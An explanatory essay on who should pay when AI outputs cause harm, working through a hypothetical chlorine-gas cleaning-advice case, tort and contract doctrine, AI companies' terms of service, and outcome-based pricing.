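# Should AI Companies That Profit From Outputs Also Pay for the Harm Outputs Cause?

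## What would it mean to tie the value of AI outputs to liability for their harms?

Liability for AI outputs concerns who pays when an output causes injury or loss. An output is anything an AI system returns or does in response to an input, including text, images, code and the actions of an agent (software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf). The companies that develop AI models charge for outputs and advertise their value, but their standard contracts leave customers with most of the cost of harmful outputs. Critics want the law to make whoever takes value from outputs also pay for a share of the harm those outputs cause. Such a rule is a coupling of value and liability, or coupling for short.

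### One wrong answer, four parties

Suppose a hardware retailer's website has a shopping assistant that runs on a language model, and an AI company sells the retailer access to that model. A shopper asks how to get mould off the walls of a shared laundry room, and the assistant recommends using two cleaning products together. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. A neighbour walks in and breathes it, which costs them $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

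The case is invented, but something similar happened in New Zealand in 2023. A supermarket's meal-planning app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, offered shoppers recipes that included one for chlorine gas, according to TRT World's *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes*.

In the laundry-room case, the AI company is the provider, the retailer is the deployer, the shopper is the user and the neighbour is the third party, someone hurt by an output who has no contract with the provider. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes longer chains, in which several deployers adapt one model in sequence or in parallel and no single company sees how the whole system works. Chains can also be shorter. A person who uses ChatGPT deals directly with OpenAI, which is both provider and deployer. The user may also be the victim. CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical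 advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* that a man alleges the chatbot's medical advice nearly killed him. An output may also endanger someone other than the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a complaint alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband.

The provider earns very little from any one answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). At those rates, the provider receives three cents for an exchange with 1,250 input tokens and 500 output tokens, before the cost of running the model. Suppose the retailer makes $3 on the two bottles after paying for the answer. The shopper pays for the bottles and gets the advice free. The neighbour gets nothing from any of this and bears the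 whole $100,000 loss unless the law shifts it to someone else.

### Contract and tort

Two bodies of law could move it. One is contract law, which enforces the promises people make to each other. The laundry-room case contains two contracts, one between provider and retailer and one between retailer and shopper, and the neighbour is a party to neither. The rule that limits how a contract affects outsiders is called privity. According to a textbook summary of English contract law from Oxford University Press, it has two parts. An outsider traditionally could not sue for a benefit under other people's contract, and the parties cannot use their contract to impose a burden on an outsider. Parliament relaxed the rule about benefits in 1999, but the rule about burdens still stands, and it is the one that matters here. Because the neighbour never agreed to anything, the contract between the provider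 and the retailer cannot take away any claim the law gives the neighbour.

That claim comes from tort, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on an agreement. Under tort law, people owe certain duties to others because their conduct may hurt them. Courts did not always extend those duties down a chain of sales, and the case that did most to change this in the United States involved a chain much like the one above. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer, and was thrown from the car when a wheel made of bad wood crumbled. Buick had sold the car to the dealer and had bought the wheel from another firm. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) held for New York's highest court that Buick still owed MacPherson a duty of care, and wrote of that duty, "We have put its source in the law." The duty arises when a product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if carelessly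 made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

Buick could not excuse itself by saying that it had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier, because ordinary inspection would have found the flaw. By the same reasoning, a retailer that rents a model could not excuse itself by citing the model's reputation if ordinary testing would have exposed the dangerous advice. Cardozo left open whether the makers of component parts owe the same duty to the final user, since a bad part usually does harm only after the maker of the finished product has also failed to inspect it. Whether an AI provider is more like Buick or the wheel company depends on how much the deployer builds around the model and how well it can test the result. The analogy is limited because advice, unlike a wheel, is not a physical object.

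Most tort claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The neighbour would have to show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the injury would not have happened without the breach, that the two were linked closely enough for the law to recognise, and that real loss followed. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took reasonable care. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, often strictly. In the United States it can reach every business that helped bring the product to the consumer, and *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) recommends this feature as a useful way to think about AI. Whether a model or its output counts as a product is contested in American courts. In the European Union, new rules extend strict liability to AI products released from 9 December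 2026.

An AI system cannot pay for harm because it is not a legal person and no one can sue it, and this may cost victims money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide fault for AI-related accidents among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then told participants that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the system, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both rather than to the deployer. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. Even after allowing for this, the user or the victim took on extra blame in 26 of 95 responses.

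One participant first put 10% of the fault on the victim and 15% on the AI system, then in the second round put 25% on the victim. In a state that deducts the victim's share of fault, that change would cut the award on a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000. The participants were online workers with college degrees judging written scenarios alone, so the percentages may not carry over to real juries. The shift toward blaming the victim still matters, because nobody in the experiment had any reason to favour the company.

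When more than one defendant is at fault, the victim's recovery also depends on how the state divides the damages among them. Suppose a jury puts 90% of the fault on the retailer and 10% on the provider, and the retailer is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the neighbour collects $10,000 of the $100,000 in damages. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full amount from the provider.

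### How contracts move the cost afterwards

Contracts cannot affect the neighbour's claim, but AI companies put so much effort into them because they settle who bears the cost in the end. They do this mainly through three kinds of term. A disclaimer states that the provider does not promise accuracy, safety or fitness for a purpose. A liability cap limits the total that one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to defend another party against certain claims by outsiders and to pay what a court awards. According to Reworked, a publication on workplace technology, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims accuracy, and the cap is typically the fees of the preceding 12 months.

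Suppose the retailer paid the provider $20,000 in fees over the past year, and a court orders the retailer to pay the neighbour $100,000. If the retailer tries to recover that money from the provider, the disclaimer weakens any argument that the provider promised a correct answer. Even if the retailer wins, the cap limits its recovery to $20,000.

Suppose the neighbour sues the provider instead and wins. The disclaimer and the cap don't apply, because the neighbour agreed to neither. But if the retailer has promised to indemnify the provider against such claims, the provider can recover the whole $100,000 from the retailer, so long as the retailer is solvent and a court will enforce the promise. Making providers liable to victims therefore does not by itself make them bear the cost. Nguyen and colleagues left the split between developer and deployer out of their experiment because both are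 usually corporations and can bargain over it.

### Ownership, revenue and control

"Whoever benefits should pay" can mean at least three things, and in the laundry-room case they lead to different people.

Under coupling by ownership, whoever owns the output is liable for the harm it causes. Providers' terms commonly give the customer whatever rights exist in the output, so the retailer would pay, or the shopper would if the retailer's own terms pass those rights on. The provider would pay nothing. Consumer terms already come close to this result. AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that every set of terms it studied made users liable for outputs, particularly where third parties had grievances. Ownership is easy to look up, but the provider drafts the terms, so this rule would let the provider choose who pays. It could also make the shopper pay $100,000 for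 owning a paragraph of cleaning advice, even though owning it is worth almost nothing to them.

Coupling by revenue makes everyone who earns from the output pay in proportion to what they earned. The provider took three cents and the retailer $3, so the provider owes about $990 and the retailer about $99,010. The shopper earned nothing and owes nothing, even if the warning on the bottle was in plain sight. These shares depend heavily on how the provider charges. Some AI companies have moved to outcome-based pricing, charging for results, such as resolved customer queries, instead of usage. If the provider charged the retailer $1 for each resolved query, and the retailer kept the remaining $2.03, the provider's share of the loss would rise to about $33,000, although the model, the answer and the injury were the same. A legislature would also have to decide whether to count revenue or profit,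 and how to treat free services.

Coupling by control places the cost on whoever shaped the part of the output that went wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of its conduct, so that liability for a failure can go to whoever controls the layer where it began. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of accidents. It argues that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and that if several parties can reduce it, any party that isn't liable will spend too little on doing so.

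If liability follows control, anyone in the laundry-room case except the neighbour could be liable. The provider pays if the model's information about the chemistry was wrong from the start, the retailer pays if it instructed the assistant to recommend two products wherever it could, and the shopper pays if they mixed the products despite the assistant's warning. Colorado has adopted a version of this approach for certain discrimination suits. Its 2026 law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, divides responsibility in those suits between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

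Control is hard to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The neighbour cannot see the retailer's instructions to the assistant, let alone the provider's training data. As a partial remedy, *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that where the developer or deployer controlled the logs, courts could treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a design defect and shift the burden of proof to the company.

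### What the two sides say

Critics argue that companies keep the gains from AI and pass on the losses. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that American courts should make them responsible. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier objects to companies honouring an AI's statements only when it suits them. His example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and lost. Schneier would treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it, making the deployer responsible for its actions much as an employer is responsible for those of its staff. He warns that any weaker rule would give firms an incentive to replace people with software that nobody is responsible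 for.

Air Canada, however, was a deployer that sold flights, not AI. In the laundry room case, Schneier's rule would make the hardware retailer pay and leave the AI provider's liability to its contracts. Extending liability to the AI provider requires a further argument, and providers have the most to say in their own defence on this point.

They argue that users choose what to do with an output, own the result and pay little for it. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, wrote that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*). The search company Perplexity has argued in a copyright suit that the claim against it results from "atypical usage" by users. A provider can add that it sells one model to thousands of businesses and cannot know that one of them stocks bleach,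 whereas the retailer knows what it stocks.

The price is probably the hardest part of this defence to dismiss. At three cents an answer, all the provider's revenue from 3.3 million answers would pay for one injury like the neighbour's, leaving nothing to run the model. Critics can reply that a price that doesn't cover the injuries is too low, and that the neighbour is bearing the rest of the cost.

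## How do AI companies claim the value of what their models produce?

The three cents in the laundry-room example pay for the use of the model, and the provider does not claim to own the answer. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns the output, as far as the law allows, and the company assigns the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output". OpenAI's *Business Terms* and *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same clause. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make a similar assignment, also with the words "if any", on condition that the user complies with the terms. This complicates the charge that AI companies keep the gains and pass on the losses, because on paper they give the output to the user.

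### What "if any" means

The two words are there because the companies may have no rights in the outputs to give. American copyright law protects only works with a human author. Henderson and Lemley (2025) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright mostly does not cover model outputs. They find it hard to say what a generative AI company sells beyond access to the computers that produce the response.

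Suppose the hardware retailer has a model write its product descriptions, and a competitor copies them. Under the provider's terms, the retailer owns the descriptions, but it may have no copyright to enforce against the competitor. If an employee rewrote the text heavily, copyright may cover the employee's contribution, which never belonged to the provider. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and its assignment of rights to one user does not cover output that others receive.

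The assignment still benefits the customer because it makes it hard for the provider to later claim a share of a successful product on the ground that its model wrote part of it. However, there are exceptions, such as speech from ChatGPT's voice feature, which OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude from the assigned rights and bar from commercial use.

OpenAI makes users responsible for their content, which includes outputs, without the "if any" that qualifies the rights it assigns them. It also says that any use of outputs is at the user's "sole risk". Users are likewise responsible for what OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, do and for the transactions they make. A user can therefore be contractually responsible for an output in which they have no enforceable rights.

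### Fees

AI companies make most of their money by charging for access. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (18 January 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, writes that the company began with consumer subscriptions, then added workplace subscriptions, usage fees for developers, and advertising and shopping for free users. Its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025.

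Strictly, developers' spending grows with the number of tokens they use, although Friar wrote that it grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* describes a developer who ran a hundred agents in parallel and used $1.3 million of OpenAI tokens in thirty days. Those tokens would have cost the same if every agent had failed, because a useless answer costs as much as a useful one of the same length.

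Usage fees also change for reasons unrelated to the value of any answer. According to Hu (2026), in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*, Friar told a conference in September that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheaper Luna model by 80% and that usage then rose roughly tenfold. If usage here means tokens, revenue from Luna about doubled while OpenAI earned a fifth as much from each answer.

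### Conversations as training material

Consumers also provide OpenAI and Anthropic with material for developing their services, and neither company pays for it. OpenAI may use consumers' inputs and outputs for this purpose, including to train models, unless they opt out of training. Anthropic has a similar rule, but even after a user opts out, it will train on conversations that the user has rated or commented on and on those it has flagged for safety review.

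Consumers who own their outputs often share the use of them with the provider, but institutional customers with separate contracts can get better terms. Anthropic's terms for schools, for instance, restrict training on customer content. A single conversation adds very little to a model trained on enormous amounts of text, so almost all of its value to the provider comes from being combined with millions of others.

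### Bans on competing models

Both companies also restrict how customers may use the outputs they own. OpenAI forbids consumers to use output to develop models that compete with its own. Its business terms allow limited exceptions, such as fine-tuning (further training) models that OpenAI supplies. Anthropic's consumer ban is wider and covers any competing product or service.

The case for such bans is that a provider may spend billions of dollars developing a model, and a rival could then copy much of its ability for the price of the tokens. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce them. With no copyright in the output, the provider has to rely on contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would amount to a private copyright, so a ban on reusing text that nobody owns could fail, though federal courts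 differ on how far the override extends. Under the privity rule, the ban also doesn't bind a developer who finds a model's outputs on a public website, because that developer never agreed to the provider's terms.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, some companies had suspended accounts over these terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. They also point out that AI companies trained their own models largely on other people's content, generally without permission.

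In 2026 the question became an international dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is not in itself illegal. If Henderson and Lemley are right about the contracts, American companies would have a weak case in court, which may be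 one reason the dispute has moved to governments.

Critics can fairly ask why a company that keeps control over outputs for its own benefit should have no responsibility for them. But the ban covers only one use of outputs, and it does not help the provider foresee or prevent harm from other uses, such as a shopper mixing two cleaning fluids.

### Credit for discoveries

AI companies also take public credit for what their models find. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that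 the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic responded in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. Its consumer terms do permit training on conversations, so the terms alone cannot show whether it trained on the transcripts. An outsider would need to know which terms covered the Copenhagen account and what Anthropic did with the data.

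Taking credit for a model's work earns a company no fee, but it advertises the model to customers and investors. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which make the user responsible for everything Claude does on the user's behalf. Anthropic can reply that it ran the 950 agents itself and would have been responsible for any damage they caused. That is a good reply in this case, but it is weaker when a company advertises a discovery that a customer made with its model, because the company is then taking credit for work whose risks the customer bore.

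### A share of the results

OpenAI has also discussed taking part of what its customers earn. In her January post, Friar predicted that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy, licensing, intellectual-property agreements and outcome-based pricing would "share in the value created". She said on OpenAI's podcast that if a customer licensed the technology and discovered a successful drug, "we get a licensed portion of all its sales", as quoted in *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. At Davos in January, she spoke of taking a licence to the drug itself, which The Information reported under the headline "OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries".

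Some users took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of their discoveries. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this. Weil said that large organisations had expressed interest in such partnerships, but that OpenAI had none at the time and any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company. The ownership clause supports Weil, since OpenAI has already assigned its rights in the output to the user. The clause is less secure for future outputs, because OpenAI can change its consumer terms to users' disadvantage with 30 days' notice.

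In February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a slightly different bargain, in which OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" on what the company discovered (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). He too said that no such partnership existed. Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, predicted that biotech companies would not accept such a deal. One difficulty is that laboratory work and clinical trials usually cost far more than the AI does, so a royalty on every sale could be a very expensive way to save on software.

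Under Altman's bargain, OpenAI loses the computing costs if no drug emerges, while under Friar's its income depends on sales. Suppose a drug has $1 billion in annual sales and OpenAI takes 2%, or $20 million. If the drug then injures patients and the manufacturer pays them $300 million, OpenAI still receives $20 million on that year's sales. The injuries would reduce its income only by reducing later sales, unless the contract also shared losses.

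No royalty deal of this kind appears to have become public by early December 2026. Instead, the AI companies bought biotech businesses. OpenAI acquired Orchestra Bio, which makes agents that help pharmaceutical companies manage drug development (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). A week later, Anthropic announced that it had bought Mithril Medicine, which has one full-time employee and is developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026) reports that Mithril's founder used Claude to run experiments across 11 contract laboratories and went from an idea to results in mice in under 18 months.

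The Mithril purchase is the clearest case of a provider taking the value of a result, since any profit from the treatments would go to Anthropic's own subsidiary. The subsidiary would also develop and perhaps sell the treatments, and drug makers already face liability to patients. The same company would therefore receive much of the profit and bear much of the liability, even without a new rule for AI.

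### Paying by result

OpenAI has moved faster on outcome-based pricing. In late August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could choose to pay only when the AI completed a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation. The prices and terms are not public. Friar confirmed in September that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes. In July, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, had predicted that corporate IT teams would turn their attention to such pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents this way, so he has an interest in the prediction. Sierra promises in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that in most cases the buyer pays nothing for an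 unresolved conversation.

The best-documented example is Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Fin answers questions from a business's customers, and the business pays $0.99 for each one it resolves. Intercom's help pages explain the pricing rules, mainly in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher).

Intercom charges a business only if Fin has given the customer an answer, so there is no charge when Fin only returns a greeting, or asks a clarifying question and gets no reply. Once Fin has answered, the conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms it by typing something like "Ok thanks", or leaves without asking for more help, in which case Intercom assumes that the answer worked. For businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, Fin's pricing page says this happens after 24 hours of silence. Intercom charges once per conversation, however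 many questions Fin answers in it.

Intercom normally doesn't charge the business if the customer asks for a person, and it doesn't charge if the software detects frustration and passes the conversation to staff. But if a frustrated customer just leaves, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. It removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

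Intercom's own software counts the resolutions, though the business can look up every conversation it paid for. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, acknowledged that the company relies on "basic rules" to decide whether a resolution succeeded, and said she expected AI to check the quality of answers in future. According to the interview's introduction, Intercom charges only when a customer confirms the answer, but the help pages contradict this. Zendesk, a competitor, already has a language model check each resolution within 72 hours, according to TNW.

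Fin's billing rules don't depend on whether the answer was true. Suppose the laundry room advice had come from Fin. The shopper types "thanks" and closes the chat, so Intercom has a confirmed resolution and charges the retailer 99 cents. The shopper then mixes the two products. After the gas escapes, the shopper is more likely to call an ambulance than to reopen the chat, in which case the charge stands. If the shopper does reopen it and ask for help, Intercom gives up the 99 cents. That refund covers only the price of the answer, so compensation for the neighbour would have to come from somewhere else.

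TNW describes outcome-based pricing as a transfer of risk from the buyer to the seller, and O'Reilly likewise says that Intercom now carries much of the risk. This is true for answers that visibly fail. But the seller earns the same fee for a wrong answer that convinces the customer as for a correct one, and convincing wrong answers are the most likely to hurt somebody. The seller has some reason to avoid them, since a business that finds bad answers in its records can cancel. This incentive works better for a misstated refund policy, which customers complain to the business about, than for an injury to a stranger.

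The price also shows how far this model is from charging for computation. TNW suggests that sellers charge around a dollar per resolution partly because they must recover the cost of failed attempts. To break even on computing, a seller must charge the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If an attempt costs three cents and half succeed, the break-even price is six cents. At 99 cents, the seller would cover its computing costs even if only about 3% of attempts succeeded. Fin's conversations may well cost more than three cents, and Intercom also has to pay for staff and software, but failures alone are unlikely to explain the price. O'Reilly offers a better explanation: buyers compare the price with what they pay a human to resolve the same query.

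Intercom has since widened what it charges for. It says it now bills per "outcome", which includes a planned handover to a human. It charges $9.99 for identifying a promising sales prospect, ten times as much as for answering a question. The seller defines success, and each addition to the definition gives it another event to bill.

### Which claims attach to a particular output?

These ways of taking value differ in how closely they connect a company's income to one identifiable output. The table ranks them from most to least direct.

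| Rank | Claim | Connection to a particular output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcome-based pricing | One charge for one conversation or task, if it meets the seller's definition of success |
| 2 | Usage fees | A charge for every output, whatever it is worth |
| 3 | Royalties and ownership of products | Income follows the value of the result, which depends on many outputs and much human work |
| 4 | Subscriptions and advertising | Income from a user's access or attention, spread over many outputs |
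| 5 | Training on conversations | An output may improve a later model by an amount nobody can measure |
| 6 | Bans on competing models | Protects the company's sales in general |
| 7 | Credit for discoveries | Names a particular output but brings no payment for it |

Usage fees rank above royalties because a provider can in principle match each charge to the tokens that produced it, whereas a drug might draw on thousands of outputs over several years. Ranking by the amount of money at stake would change the order. A court applying coupling by revenue could easily calculate the seller's income from the laundry-room answer, though the sum would be tiny. A drug royalty could bring in millions, but if the drug hurt someone, the court would have to work out whether any of the model's outputs had contributed to the defect.

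## What do the contracts say about who pays when an output does harm?

A customer who loses money because of a bad output faces up to six clauses, usually in the same order. The provider makes no promise about the quality of the output and tells the customer to check it. It excludes liability for some kinds of loss and caps its liability for the rest. If an outsider sues the provider, the customer may have to pay the resulting costs. A customer with a claim against the provider may have to bring it alone before a private arbitrator instead of joining others in court.

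OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for consumers and another for businesses. The table compares their American consumer terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer Services Agreement in force since 1 January 2026. According to a machine-written summary in its *OpenAI Business Terms*, the newer agreement keeps the 12-month cap and compulsory arbitration.

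| Clause | ChatGPT, consumers | Claude, consumers | ChatGPT and API, businesses | Claude, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of quality | None | None | Service will match its documentation | None |
| Excluded losses | Indirect | Direct and indirect | Indirect, with exceptions | Indirect |
| Cap | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
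| Customer covers outsiders' claims | Organisations only | Everyone | Claims about its apps, content or breaches | Claims about its inputs or banned uses |
| Disputes | Arbitration, no class actions | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration | Arbitration, no class actions |

### "As is"

Both companies supply their services "as is", meaning that they make none of the unspoken promises American courts often read into a sale, such as a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. Anthropic prints its consumer disclaimer in capitals "to make sure that you see it".

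Businesses get slightly more from OpenAI, which promises that its service will match its documentation in all material respects. That promise would help the hardware retailer if a documented feature failed to work, but not with the chlorine advice, because OpenAI declines to promise that outputs are accurate. It accepts no liability for beta services.

Some disclaimers cover the same uses that companies sell their products for. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Healthcare, yet its service terms state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It tells clinicians who use the healthcare product to verify the output and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient. OpenAI also describes the output of its financial products as informational and leaves the customer responsible for any decision. Microsoft's terms for Copilot went further and described the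 assistant as being for "entertainment purposes only". The company has promised to change that wording.

Such warnings may prevent some injuries by prompting users to check outputs, as a doctor ought to do with a machine's suggestion. But the warnings also give the provider an easy defence, because it can advertise a product for a profession and then point to the warning when a professional relies on the product.

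### The duty to check

Besides giving the warning, OpenAI requires consumers to evaluate outputs for accuracy before using or sharing them, with human review where appropriate. They must not use output about a person for any purpose that could materially affect that person, such as making a medical, legal, employment or housing decision. Read literally, this ban could apply to someone who asks about their own symptoms and acts on the reply. Anthropic requires its business customers to pass the warning on, so the retailer would have to tell shoppers to check the assistant's factual claims themselves.

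After an injury, the provider can use these duties to argue that the customer caused the loss by skipping the check. The duties also reduce the value of what the customer paid for. If checking a three-cent answer takes five minutes and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the check costs $2.50, more than 80 times the price of the answer.

Checking is sometimes easy, as when a programmer runs generated code against a set of tests. But a person who asks which cleaning products to combine probably does so because they don't know the chemistry, and they can check the answer only by consulting another source, which they could have done in the first place.

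### Excluded losses and caps

All four contracts exclude indirect or consequential losses, which depend on the customer's particular circumstances. Lawyers distinguish these from direct losses, which follow naturally from a failure. If a coding agent deletes the retailer's order database, the cost of restoring it is probably a direct loss, and the sales the retailer misses while its website is down are probably indirect.

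Direct and indirect damages are often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's terms exclude indirect damages "including lost profits", which could mean all lost profits or only the indirect ones. Courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, but Anthropic's business customers agree that neither side counts as the drafter.

The cap applies to whatever loss remains. For consumers, OpenAI sets it at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months for the service that caused the loss, whichever is greater. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year can recover at most $240, which is less than 5% of the loss if a wrong answer costs them $5,000. A free user can recover at most $100, and so can a subscriber who has paid only $60.

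Anthropic counts only six months of payments, so the same $20 subscription gives a cap of $120. Its American consumer terms also exclude direct losses, so on a literal reading Anthropic owes an injured user nothing. The cap is a fallback in case a court refuses to enforce the exclusion.

Anthropic's terms also protect it better against tort claims. OpenAI caps its liability "under these Terms", and an injured user might argue that a tort claim arises outside them. Anthropic's clause expressly includes tort and negligence, which rules out that argument, if a court will enforce the clause at all.

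Businesses can recover larger sums, but sometimes a smaller share of their losses. Suppose a company paid a provider $60,000 over the past year and lost $2 million because of a faulty output. Even if it proves a breach of contract and the whole loss is direct, it can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the loss. If $40,000 of the loss was the cost of restoring data and the remaining $1.96 million was indirect, it can recover only the $40,000, and if the whole loss was indirect, it can recover nothing.

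The business caps also limit what the customer owes the provider. This is fairer than the consumer terms, which protect only the company. OpenAI's business cap and its exclusion of indirect losses don't apply to gross negligence (a serious departure from reasonable care) or wilful misconduct. A customer who could prove either might recover the full $2 million. Anthropic's business terms have no such exception.

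However, mutual caps protect the customer less than they appear to, because neither contract applies the cap to indemnities. The providers' indemnities mainly cover intellectual property claims, while the customer's can extend to physical injury and financial loss.

### Covering the provider's losses

In the laundry-room case, the provider could pass the neighbour's $100,000 claim to the retailer only if the retailer had promised to indemnify it. OpenAI's business customers agree to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build and to their content, which includes outputs. Under these terms, which cover both the shopping assistant and its advice, the retailer would owe the full $100,000 and the provider's legal fees, however little it had paid for the model.

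Business customers' promise to cover claims against OpenAI has broadened. An earlier version of OpenAI's business terms covered claims about customers' applications and inputs but did not mention outputs separately. Adding outputs matters most to a business that uses ChatGPT internally and has built no application. If an employee sends a client a harmful answer from ChatGPT, the business now has to cover a resulting claim against OpenAI, which it might not have had to do before.

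Anthropic asks less of its business customers, who must cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that its policies forbid. The retailer could say that the neighbour's claim concerns an output and that recommending cleaning products doesn't violate those policies. Anthropic could answer that the shopper's question and the retailer's instructions were both inputs, and that the bad advice came from them. The retailer has the stronger argument if the model simply got the chemistry wrong. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law.

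For consumers, the positions are reversed. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations to indemnify it, while Anthropic asks everyone. Anthropic's American clause covers any loss related to a person's use of the service. Suppose a free Claude user passes the same cleaning advice to a neighbour, who is hurt and wins $100,000 from Anthropic. On paper, the user owes Anthropic that sum plus its lawyers' fees, while Anthropic's liability to the user is capped at $100.

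The clause covers much more than the use of Claude to defraud or defame, although Anthropic could say that it needs the clause for those cases and has little reason to pursue an ordinary user who could never pay. In the United Kingdom, Anthropic offers the service to consumers without asking them for a comparable indemnity.

### Arbitration

OpenAI's consumers agree to settle disputes through arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. In arbitration, a private decision-maker, usually paid by the parties, settles the dispute in place of a judge or jury. Consumers must try to resolve the dispute informally for up to 60 days before filing. They also give up jury trials and class actions, in which one case decides the claims of many people. They can still take an individual claim to small claims court.

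The class-action waiver makes the cap more effective. With a maximum of $240 at stake, a lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $80, too little to cover the time it takes to read the contract. A class action could combine 1,000 such claims into a case worth $240,000. Under OpenAI's terms, however, when 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50. The 1,000 users would need 20 arbitrations, each with its own arbitrator and set of fees.

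Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and OpenAI agrees not to seek its legal fees from a consumer unless the claim is frivolous. But separate arbitrators could rule differently on the same faulty output, and no jury would hear the cases.

The neighbour, who did not sign the contract, keeps the right to go to court, but companies that did not sign it have also tried to use its arbitration clause. *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025) reports that ChatGPT subscribers accused Microsoft of forcing OpenAI into a cloud computing deal. Microsoft told the court that the subscribers were trying to avoid OpenAI's arbitration clause. The dispute concerned competition rather than a harmful output, but it shows that a supplier may claim the benefit of terms it never signed.

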